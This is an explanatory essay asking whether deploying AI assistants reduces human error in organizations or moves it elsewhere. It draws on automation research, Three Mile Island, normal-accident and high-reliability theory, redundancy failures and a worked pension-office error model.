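# Does deploying AI assistants relocate rather than reduce human error in organizations?

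## What does it mean to say that error is relocated?

An AI assistant is a system that drafts, recommends, flags or acts on a task for which a person or organization remains responsible. Hospitals, banks, software firms and government offices use such systems to save time and because people misread, forget, mistype and get tired. Researchers who studied earlier automation, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants, found that people still made mistakes, but at other points in the work. They set the machine up wrongly, trusted it when it had failed, or could not take over when it stopped. Error is relocated when people err at different points in the work or when different people err, and the same deployment may also reduce the total number of errors.

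### Where people can go wrong

Suppose a clerk at a pension office writes to members to tell them what they will receive when they retire. For each letter, the clerk opens the member's file, reads the years of service and the salary, looks up the rate, calculates the amount and types the letter. The clerk can open the wrong file, misread a date or swap two digits, but most of these mistakes affect only one letter.

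Now the office buys an AI assistant that reads the file and drafts the letter, and the clerk checks the draft and sends it. The typing slips largely disappear. People still affect the result at six points.

| Point | What a person can get wrong | How far it spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of system | A manager buys an assistant that its vendor tried only on simpler pension schemes | Every letter of the kinds it handles badly |
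| Setup | A technician connects it to last year's rate table | Every letter that uses a rate |
| Instructions and data | A clerk attaches the wrong member's file | One letter |
| Review | A clerk reads a draft with a wrong amount and sends it | One letter |
| Takeover | The assistant goes down, and a clerk who has not worked out a pension for a year does it badly by hand | The letters written during the outage |
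| Maintenance | The law changes in April and nobody updates the template | Every affected letter from April on |

A human error is an action or omission by a person that departs from what the task required, whether or not it causes harm. Setup errors are mistakes in choosing, configuring, connecting or updating the assistant, and they can affect every case it handles. Pilots were making setup errors with automation long before office workers were. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a crew who entered their starting position into the navigation computer as a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error before take-off, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the system in flight.

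A review miss is a wrong output that a human reviewer saw and let through. If an office has a clerk read every draft the assistant writes, every wrong letter that goes out counts as a review miss, whatever else went wrong earlier. The assistant's bad draft is not a human error, but it becomes one when the clerk sends it. Some relocation is therefore a change in how errors are classified. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a related habit in fields from aviation to medicine: when a system fails, people with a stake in it blame erratic individuals at the point of work and assume the system itself was sound.

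The psychologist James Reason supplied the usual terms for tracing errors to earlier causes. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, sorted errors by when they take effect. An active failure is an error at the point of work with immediate effect, such as typing 1,840 for 1,480. A latent condition is a flaw, such as the old rate table, that designers, managers or maintainers left earlier and that goes unnoticed until something triggers it. Reason first called these latent failures, but the later name fits better because, as Reason (2000) pointed out in *Human error*, the decisions behind them may be mistaken but need not be. For example, the manager may have bought the best assistant on the market. Counting every upstream flaw as somebody's mistake therefore overstates how much error has been relocated.

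Reason's evidence came from an industry body's analysis of 180 reports of significant events in nuclear power from 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. By Reason's estimate, people had created at least 92% of these, but operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the others began in maintenance or in management decisions. The figures show where problems began in plants that already had many alarms and automatic shutdowns. They cannot show that automation shifted errors from operators to managers and designers, because good safeguards against operators' slips would raise the share of problems that began elsewhere even if managers and designers made no more errors than before.

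Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the US road-safety agency, claimed outright in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that self-driving software has moved human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, the coding. She argued that error there is latent and so harder to deal with. In March 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the correct laser readings. The example shows where the mistake entered, but not whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

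### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article about process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that automation leaves plenty of room for human error. It starts from a view Bainbridge attributed to designers, that operators are unreliable and inefficient and the system should therefore do without them.

Her first reply was that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures, and wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because staff may report some errors more readily than others and analysts may disagree about where an error began.

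A designer who tries to remove the operator also leaves the operator with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks fall to the operator by default, whether or not people do them well, and Bainbridge observed that the operator may get little support in doing them. In the pension office, they are the awkward files, those involving two periods of service, a divorce or a disputed start date.

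Automation also adds duties, since somebody has to take over when the machine fails. Operators step in when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. Skills fade without use, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising AI agents, assistants that carry out a series of steps on their own, likewise wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Operators also lose their feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build up that feel, but someone who must take over an automated plant at once doesn't have that time.

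Somebody also has to watch the machine while it works. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argued that monitoring is "an impossible task" because the company installed the computer to do the job better than the operator can. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

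Not all of this applies to a clerk with a draft letter. The job does change in the way she described. People who use generative AI move from producing text to checking it, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and checking has its own burdens and failures. But reading each draft is different from watching a dial that hardly moves. The office version of the vigilance problem is closer to what *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes, where a user keeps reviewing and approving an agent's actions but gives only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. The "impossible task" applies less well, because the clerk doesn't have to check at the computer's speed. The clerk can get out the file and redo the sum, but then the assistant has saved little except typing. Review in an office is limited mostly by the time and effort it takes.

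Bainbridge concluded that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties, and that resolving them may take even more ingenuity than the automation did. She did not claim that automation leaves the number of errors unchanged.

### Why the rest of the task does not stay the same

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and they have to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore rejected the method of sorting functions by whether people or machines should perform them, which Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human-factors engineering, proposed in 1951. His successors nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Applied to an AI assistant, the method would list the steps in a job, hand over the ones that people do badly, and subtract those errors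 from the total. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, described the underlying assumption, the substitution principle, which holds that a new device is neutral and that putting it into a system has only the effects that people intended. They argued that this works only when the parts do not interact and do not appreciably wear.

In the pension office, a clerk who worked out a pension by hand had to read the file, and so might notice a missing year of service. Nobody had listed this check as a step in the process. It is lost when an AI assistant takes over the calculation, unless the office adds a separate check.

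Pilots who lose an engine on take-off may shut down the wrong one, so some twin-propeller aircraft carry a device that senses the loss of power and feathers the propeller on that side, turning its blades edge-on to the air. Wiener and Curry described a 1979 Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles on which a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke and the device feathered the propeller of a healthy right engine. This led the crew to make the mistake the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific and people died. False activations were not unusual on that type of aircraft.

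This is enough to show that we can't reliably predict how many errors an organization will make by subtracting the ones an AI assistant removes from the current total. But it gives no reason to expect the assistant to add as many errors as it removes.

### Endsley's restatement for AI

Forty years after Bainbridge, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, held that the old warnings apply equally to AI, and added five ironies. One was that AI is still not very intelligent. The other four get worse as AI gets better:

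- The more adaptive the system, the less people understand it. A system that learned from data has no readable rules, and it may change with later training.
- The more capable the system, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings. They are poor judges of their own grasp of a situation: Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people felt and how aware they were.
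- The more obscure the system, the harder its limits and biases are to see. People also tend to start from its recommendation and look for evidence around it.
- The more natural its language, the less people can tell whether to trust it, because fluent prose hides the sources and conflicts in the data that a reader would use to weigh an answer.

For the pension clerk, the assistant's fluency may matter most. The clerk can often tell from a colleague's draft that the colleague was unsure, but the assistant's wrong letters can read as well as its right ones.

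The charge of low intelligence was based on systems like the ChatGPT of early 2023 and fits current systems poorly. The other four charges do not depend on it. They extend what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. As the machine makes fewer mistakes, people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one assistant gets ten letters in a hundred wrong and the clerks catch eight. A better one gets two wrong, but the clerks have stopped looking closely and catch neither, so two wrong letters still go out. If the better assistant got only one wrong, fewer wrong letters would reach members even if the clerks caught none.

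### Four outcomes

People who say that automation "moves" error can mean quite different things. Suppose that the clerks, working by hand, sent out 40 wrong letters in every batch of 1,000, each through a separate slip. With the assistant, any of these might follow:

- Fewer errors. Ten wrong letters go out per batch. All ten may come from setup and review, in which case error has moved and also fallen.
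- The same number elsewhere. Forty still go out, now because clerks attach the wrong file or approve bad drafts.
- Different kinds of error. Swapped digits vanish, and letters appear that cite a rule which does not exist. This alone leaves the count open.
- Rarer but larger errors. Batch after batch is clean, and then someone connects the wrong rate table and all 1,000 letters are wrong.

In that last case, the verdict depends on what the office counts. The bad batch contains one setup error instead of 40 slips, but 1,000 wrong letters instead of 40. If one batch in 25 goes bad, the old and new ways of working produce the same number of wrong letters. If it happens less often, fewer members get a wrong figure, though the office may still dread the week when 1,000 of them do. Earl Wiener thought a similar change might be happening in cockpits. In *Reflections on Human Error* (1989), he wrote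 that automation changes the types and severity of people's errors, and that their altered role may lead to "fewer, but more critical errors".

There is a good case that automation simply reduces error. Organizations often automate to eliminate frequent mistakes, which can be worthwhile even if many rare new ones appear. Despite all the accidents they collected, Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, in the United States and worldwide, after Congress mandated the ground proximity warning system in 1974. Pilots often denounced the system's false alarms, which are potentially dangerous, but Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance. They added that nobody can know how many aircraft it has saved. This points to a bias throughout the literature, because investigators write reports on the crashes that automation helped to cause but not on those it prevented.

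In a 2021 Shift Magazine article, Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, said that automation displaces error rather than removing it. The article also reported that the accident rate for commercial jets fell from about 4 per million departures in 1959 to 1.4 in 2012, and credited automation with part of the improvement. Dixon could be right about every remaining accident even though passengers are safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists reasons to hope for a similar improvement from AI systems that do AI research. More capable systems could make fewer errors than people, their logs make their work easier to audit, and managers can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. No error counts support these expectations yet.

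The ground proximity warning also differs from the pension assistant in that it monitors the person doing the work, whereas Bainbridge's operator monitors a device that does the work. Wiener and Curry treated automated control and automated monitoring as independent choices. An office can likewise have an AI assistant draft letters for a clerk to check, or have it check letters that a clerk has drafted. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly when the clerk does the checking.

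## What do the two main theories of organizational accidents predict?

An office that adds an AI assistant has more parts in its process, whether the assistant does the work or checks it. The two main theories of organizational accidents differ on how well organizations cope with that. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after a nuclear accident in 1979, holds that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent one. High-reliability research, which began in the 1980s, holds that well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology for decades with hardly any serious accidents. Both concern rare disasters, so neither directly predicts how often an office makes ordinary errors.

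### Three Mile Island

Perrow's case was Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted on 28 March 1979. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, and the US nuclear regulator, in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, between them give this sequence:

1. A faulty valve let water into the wrong part of the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater, which Perrow thought probably started the accident. The pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically, as they should.
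2. The backup pumps could not help, because somebody had left two valves closed after a routine test. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) put this first in its list of six failures a week later.
3. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.
4. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. The plant had installed the indicator after the valve failed once before, but it showed only what signal the controls had sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

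No gauge measured how much water covered the core, so the operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. That level was high and rising, so they believed the core was covered and worried instead that the tank would fill completely, which can damage the system. They cut the emergency cooling water to about half, and the core overheated. By then so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. When the pressure spiked, they attributed the reading to a faulty instrument, which was plausible because other instruments were faulty.

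The President's Commission that investigated the accident blamed nearly everyone, but the operators most of all. Perrow disagreed, writing in his book *Normal Accidents* that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he argued that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures on its own, but the combination defeated them.

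He also doubted that the operators could have recognized cutting the cooling water as an error. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing when a relief valve stuck open there. That reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and suffered no damage. An engineer from the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging it to warn other plants, but colleagues delayed the memo, partly because some feared that leaving the water on would overfill the tank. The company sent out the new instruction after Three Mile Island. Another plant followed it some months later with dangerous results, and the industry went back to something closer to the old rule. Perrow called such mistakes "retrospective errors". Investigators blame operators for the departures from procedure that end in accidents, and never hear about the ones that worked. Anyone who counts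 human errors before and after automation has the same problem, because the count depends partly on how things turned out.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. Perrow called systems with little of this complexity linear. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack between steps, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

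| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Most manufacturing. A fault halfway along an assembly line does not interact in surprising ways with one at the end | A dam. People can understand what failed, but they cannot isolate it from the rest |
| Complex | A university. Departments affect one another in odd ways, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a decision | A nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes |

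A normal accident happens when several small failures interact in a complex, tightly coupled system. It is "normal" in the sense that the possibility is inherent in the system. Perrow thought such accidents were rare, and far outnumbered by preventable accidents in which a single component fails.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage because they need both central and local control. Tight coupling leaves no time to consult, and only people at the top can see the whole system, so control has to be central. But when complexity produces an odd combination of small faults, only the people close to the work can make sense of it, so they need control too. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign.

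He also did not think that more safety equipment would solve the problem, because the equipment makes the system more complex. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island was itself a safety improvement, like the propeller-feathering device in the Swift Aire crash. An official of the company that built the reactor was reluctant to add a gauge for the water level in the core, because it would make other problems worse.

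### The high-reliability reply

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs a hazardous operation for long periods with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out how such organizations avoid accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five practices. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarized these for an AI audience in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). The carrier examples below come from *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), and the software examples come from *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026).

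- Preoccupation with failure. People study every near miss, and treat a long spell without any as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and works out why.
- Reluctance to simplify. People with different expertise propose rival explanations and check one another. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and the air boss oversees them.
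- Sensitivity to operations. A small group follows the whole system and keeps asking whether its known inputs explain what it is doing. Three Mile Island shows what happens without such a group: according to Perrow, it took a newcomer, some two hours into the accident, to have the insight that saved the rest of the core.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise handling surprises. Some software operators deliberately break parts of a live service to rehearse its recovery, which they call chaos engineering.
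- Deference to expertise. Whoever knows most about a problem can act on it, regardless of rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

If this is right, Perrow's dilemma about control has a solution. The organization follows central rules on ordinary days, and front-line staff make the decisions in a crisis.

### How good is the evidence?

High-reliability researchers picked organizations that already had good safety records. Leveson and colleagues object that studying only these organizations cannot show whether their practices produced the records, since organizations with bad records may do many of the same things. The chosen organizations also had unusual advantages. Air traffic control had used much the same technology for 30 years. The Navy's aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises and could call off flying in bad weather without major consequences.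 The Navy and the air traffic service are public bodies without competitors, whereas a company that stops work whenever somebody is uneasy may lose its customers. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. Few users of an AI assistant know that much about it, and what they know may be out of date after the next update.

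Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's authority is also limited to actions that lead to a safe state, because an aircraft that does not land can usually go round again over an empty sea. At busy airports, however, pilots who went round again have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. A pension clerk who can hold back a doubtful letter has similar authority as long as the letter can wait, but a clerk who can change the amount on the spot needs to know much more.

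Normal accident theory has the opposite weakness, in that it is hard to say what would count against it. A long safe record does not, because normal accidents are rare. Leveson and colleagues tried comparing industries instead. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident and commercial flying is very safe, while mining, which he placed low on both dimensions, has always been dangerous. They also cite accidents at chemical plants against him, which is unfair, since he classed those plants as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. He said a test would need more rigorous concepts and systems he had not already looked at. His encyclopedia entry reports one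 such test, by Wolf and Berniker, who measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and found support for the theory.

People who use the theory disagree about which accidents fit it. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow wrote in his own entry that Chernobyl was not a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of an accident in which no single component failed.

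The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known direct comparison in 1993, when he examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear-weapons system and asked which theory explained them better. High-reliability theory did worse, according to Perrow, whose own theory was the other one. He says that training was often ineffective and organizations failed to learn from accidents, because the groups within them were protecting their own interests. One alarming episode from the period came in 1979, when, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), early-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after someone inserted training data just as a circuit briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

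Sagan's near misses did not lead to nuclear war, and Leveson and colleagues remark that they can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences. They count against the view that organizations reliably learn from every anomaly, but they do not establish that a catastrophe was bound to happen. A wrong letter that a clerk happens to catch is ambiguous in the same way.

### When another check makes things worse

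Engineers add redundancy, such as a spare part or a second check, because two things are less likely to fail at once than one is to fail alone. High-reliability researchers saw redundancy as a strength of the organizations they studied. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure, and described three ways adding them could backfire.

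Redundancy can fail when a single cause defeats every safeguard at once. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. The added safeguard can also be the cause. An extra engine protects an aircraft against losing power, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Likewise, an extra guard might be working for the thieves.

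People may also rely on one another to catch mistakes. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspected that the reviewers missed this partly because there were so many of them, but nobody knows whether a smaller group would have caught it.

Finally, people may use the added safety to take greater risks. The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a backup rubber seal behind the primary one. Leveson and colleagues explain that the backup failed along with the primary seal, and that confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

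Sagan's argument was theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested it by simulating a guard force. In the model, shared causes were enough to make security fall as the force grew, and guards who relied on one another made the fall worse. Riskier behaviour did not cause a backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to one. The model assumes that infiltrators get in more easily as the force outgrows its supervisors, so it shows how a backfire could happen but not how often one does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, observed that the same issues arise wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task, and reviewing an AI's output can be such a task.

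Leveson and colleagues argue that redundancy protects against components that fail randomly and independently, but does little about a design flaw, which a duplicate may share. For example, running a second copy of the pension assistant might catch an occasional wrong figure, but if the model is bad at divorce settlements, both copies will misread them.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

Leveson and colleagues think both camps make a more basic mistake by assuming that accidents come from things failing. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that is never built is safe even though it produces nothing.

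Their clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander. Extending its legs during descent produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software registered these signals as a landing and shut off the engines. The lander crashed although every component had worked as specified, because the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

A similar accident could happen in an office. Suppose the assistant flags every draft letter it is unsure about, and the clerks carefully check only the flagged drafts. If the assistant is sometimes confident but wrong, those letters go out unread. Both the assistant and the clerks did what the manager asked, so their records show no broken rules. The mistake is a setup error because it lies in how the manager divided the work.

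### Adding an assistant and a reviewer

In Perrow's terms, the pension office starts out fairly linear and loosely coupled, since a letter can sit in a tray and the office can send a correction. Having an assistant draft letters and a clerk check them hardly changes this. The theory therefore predicts ordinary component failures, such as bad drafts and errors the clerk misses, but it doesn't predict whether there will be more or fewer of these than there were slips before the assistant was introduced.

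The prediction changes if the assistant also sets up the payment, notifies the tax authority and closes the file. These steps can happen within seconds of each other, and a wrong date in one record can produce a strange figure elsewhere. Perrow's theory then predicts an occasional large accident that no single mistake explains, even if everyday errors have fallen. It also suggests how the clerk would miss the problem. A "payment verified" message may show only that the assistant ran a check, much as the indicator at Three Mile Island showed only that a signal had been sent to the valve. The clerk may then explain away the strange figure as something familiar.

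In this theory, a human reviewer can both raise and lower the risk of an accident. The reviewer is one more part for the others to interact with, but waiting for a person also adds slack between the assistant's output and its effects. The slack helps only if the reviewer has time to use it.

High-reliability research predicts that two offices with the same assistant will get different results if their practices differ. Suppose one office lets any clerk stop a batch, circulates every bad draft that a clerk catches, and has clerks calculate some pensions by hand, while the other pays clerks by the number of letters sent. The second office should have more escaped errors, meaning errors that pass every check and reach a patient, customer, market or live system. If a fair comparison found no difference, that would count strongly against high-reliability theory. If good practices helped with letters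 but failed to prevent accidents once the assistant was acting quickly on several connected systems, that would support Perrow's theory.

Sagan's three mechanisms apply in either office. The assistant and the clerk may both work from the same wrong salary record, and checks that tend to fail together stop fewer errors than independent ones. The clerk may skim drafts because the assistant is usually right, and the technician may leave a known fault unfixed because a clerk reads every draft. A manager who trusts the pair may double the caseload. All three mechanisms would move error from the calculation to the way people set up, read and schedule the work. None of these theories provides the numbers needed to tell whether the resulting errors would offset the slips that the assistant prevents.

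### Applications to AI

Min and Borch have used both theories to study trading firms, and other researchers have applied them to AI more broadly. Dietterich starts with the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with an automated defence system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy then overhauled its training for such ships and adopted many high-reliability practices. Dietterich concluded that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization, and that the AI should monitor the human team for problems such as complacency and be able to halt operations. Dietterich also concluded that nobody should deploy AI in an organization that cannot achieve high reliability.

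Dietterich's example is face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used it to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants and got 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. He thought that a police force could cope with this by having people check every alarm and look for patterns in the mistakes. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to do either. In Perrow's terms, the same software with the same error rate is loosely coupled when people have time to check its alarms and tightly coupled when they don't.

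*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, after an organization has put its software into use. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The office equivalent is a vendor that has never watched the clerks work, which is a problem the clerks cannot directly fix by being more vigilant.

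Bianchi and colleagues placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged the models of the time highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another, and they expected this to change. It has changed, as AI agents now routinely operate other software and pass work to other models. They also added two dimensions, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can deploy a model, whereas few can build a reactor, so there are far more places where something can go wrong. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on unfamiliar cases. They also pointed out that a model with the same error rate as a person, but working faster, makes more errors in the same time. That is true if the organization uses the speed to do more work. An office with a fixed number of letters to send would finish earlier,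 with about as many errors as before.

To keep coupling low, they suggested a confirmation screen that asks the user to approve an action before the system takes it. The screen uses human review as slack, which is sensible but limited. If people approve without looking, as the users in *Looks Fine to Me* tended to, the screen delays the error by a second or two without preventing it.

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. Organizations misjudge risk, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users. They argue that keeping a "human in the loop" often pushes responsibility down in this way. For example, a hospital that has a nurse check a medical chatbot can blame the nurse when dangerous advice gets through, even if the hospital never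 asked whether the chatbot suited the job.

They also disagree with Perrow about whether people can foresee such accidents, arguing that the hazards were usually well known and that organizations failed to act on them. Three Mile Island partly supports both views. An engineer at another utility had described the dynamics of the accident in a memo more than a year before, and the reactor's builder took nine months to answer him. Perrow replied that utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and that only in hindsight can people tell which one mattered. Even if someone in the industry knows about a hazard, that knowledge is of little use to an operator who cannot recognize the hazard when it occurs.

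Kroll and colleagues studied disasters, so their evidence has the opposite selection problem to that of the high-reliability researchers. As Perrow writes in his entry, investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident do not look at the plants that had A and B but no accident. Many firms, for example, are always in a rush and never have a disaster.

One example from Kroll and colleagues weakens the objection that high-reliability practices suit only public bodies with stable technology. Large internet companies keep complex, constantly changing services running by using an error budget, an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. Once a service exceeds its budget, the company can delay new features until the service is stable again. They stress that this works because leaders commit to it beforehand and because downtime damages the company's own long-term interests.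 But the companies achieve only reliability in Leveson's sense. A wrong pension letter hurts the member first, and the office may not find out for years, so the office has much less reason to stop the assistant.

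## How can one tell whether errors have fallen or only moved?

Adding up an office's mistakes says little about harm, because it gives a wrong rate table no more weight than a typing slip. A better measure counts the errors that get out from each stage of the work and weights them by the damage they do:

expected harm = the sum, over all stages, of cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

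Errors can enter at different stages of work, such as setup or drafting. Each stage has an error rate (the share of cases that go wrong there), a catch rate (the share of those errors that later checks detect and correct), and a severity (the average damage from an error that escapes). A stage's expected damage per case is its error rate times the share of errors that escape times their severity. An AI assistant has reduced error if the sum across stages falls, and has relocated error if the stages' shares of that sum change.

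### An invented example

Suppose an office produces 10,000 documents a month. Working by hand, people get 4% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those. An AI assistant gets only 2% wrong, but its errors are harder to spot, so the reviewer catches 30% of them. Each month there is also a 1% chance that a setup error spoils 2,000 documents without anyone noticing.

| | By hand | With the assistant |
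| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 30% |
| Errors that escape from drafting | 200 | 140 |
| Errors that escape from setup, on average | 0 | 20 |
| Average total | 200 | 160 |
| Total in a bad month | 200 | about 2,140 |

If all errors are equally severe, the assistant cuts expected harm by a fifth. It also changes where people make mistakes. When they worked by hand, people made 600 errors a month, 400 in drafting and 200 in review. With the assistant, they make 140 a month, all in review, plus a setup error about once every eight years.

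The average is the same whether there are 2,000 wrong documents in one month or 20 a month for 100 months. The single batch could be worse if the complaints swamp the office, but it could also be easier to put right, since one correction fixes all of it. An office that could not survive a bad month should give more weight to the 2,140 errors in that month than to the monthly average of 160.

The gain is also fragile. Any one of these changes would wipe it out:

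- The reviewer's catch rate drops from 30% to 10%, so that 180 errors escape from drafting instead of 140. Researchers have measured real reviewers' catch rates, and the verdict on many deployments depends on them.
- The monthly chance of a setup error is 3% instead of 1%.
- The errors that escape under the new system do 25% more damage on average.
- The office uses the time it saves to produce 12,500 documents a month, and a setup error spoils the same fraction of them.

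However, the example understates the errors in an office working by hand, because it assumes that such an office has no setup errors. An out-of-date rate sheet on the wall would mislead every clerk who used it.

The catch rate depends on how many errors are noticed and how many of those are then corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food-assistance programme. The AI flagged 80% of the detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged, which gives a catch rate of 64%. When reviewers relied on the AI's flags alone, lowering either figure to 60% left 17 jurisdictions meeting the target, so ignoring or mishandling a warning had about the same effect as never getting one.

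An assistant's accuracy does not show how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Why two checks are worth less than they seem

A manager who worries about the catch rate may add a second check. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

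p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. With a correlation of 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%.

| Correlation | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81% |
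| 0.3 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of errors that get past both.

Checkers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of wrong letters are easy to catch and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 55%. Each checker then misses 10% of all wrong letters, but both miss 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this explanation to a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee of why separately written programs fail together.

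Nancy Leveson, the critic of both accident theories, helped test the assumption of independence in the 1980s. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, she and Knight had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-interception program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another, and then ran a million tests on each version. Every version passed more than 99% of the tests, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Ghanem reports that two 2026 papers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial common failure.

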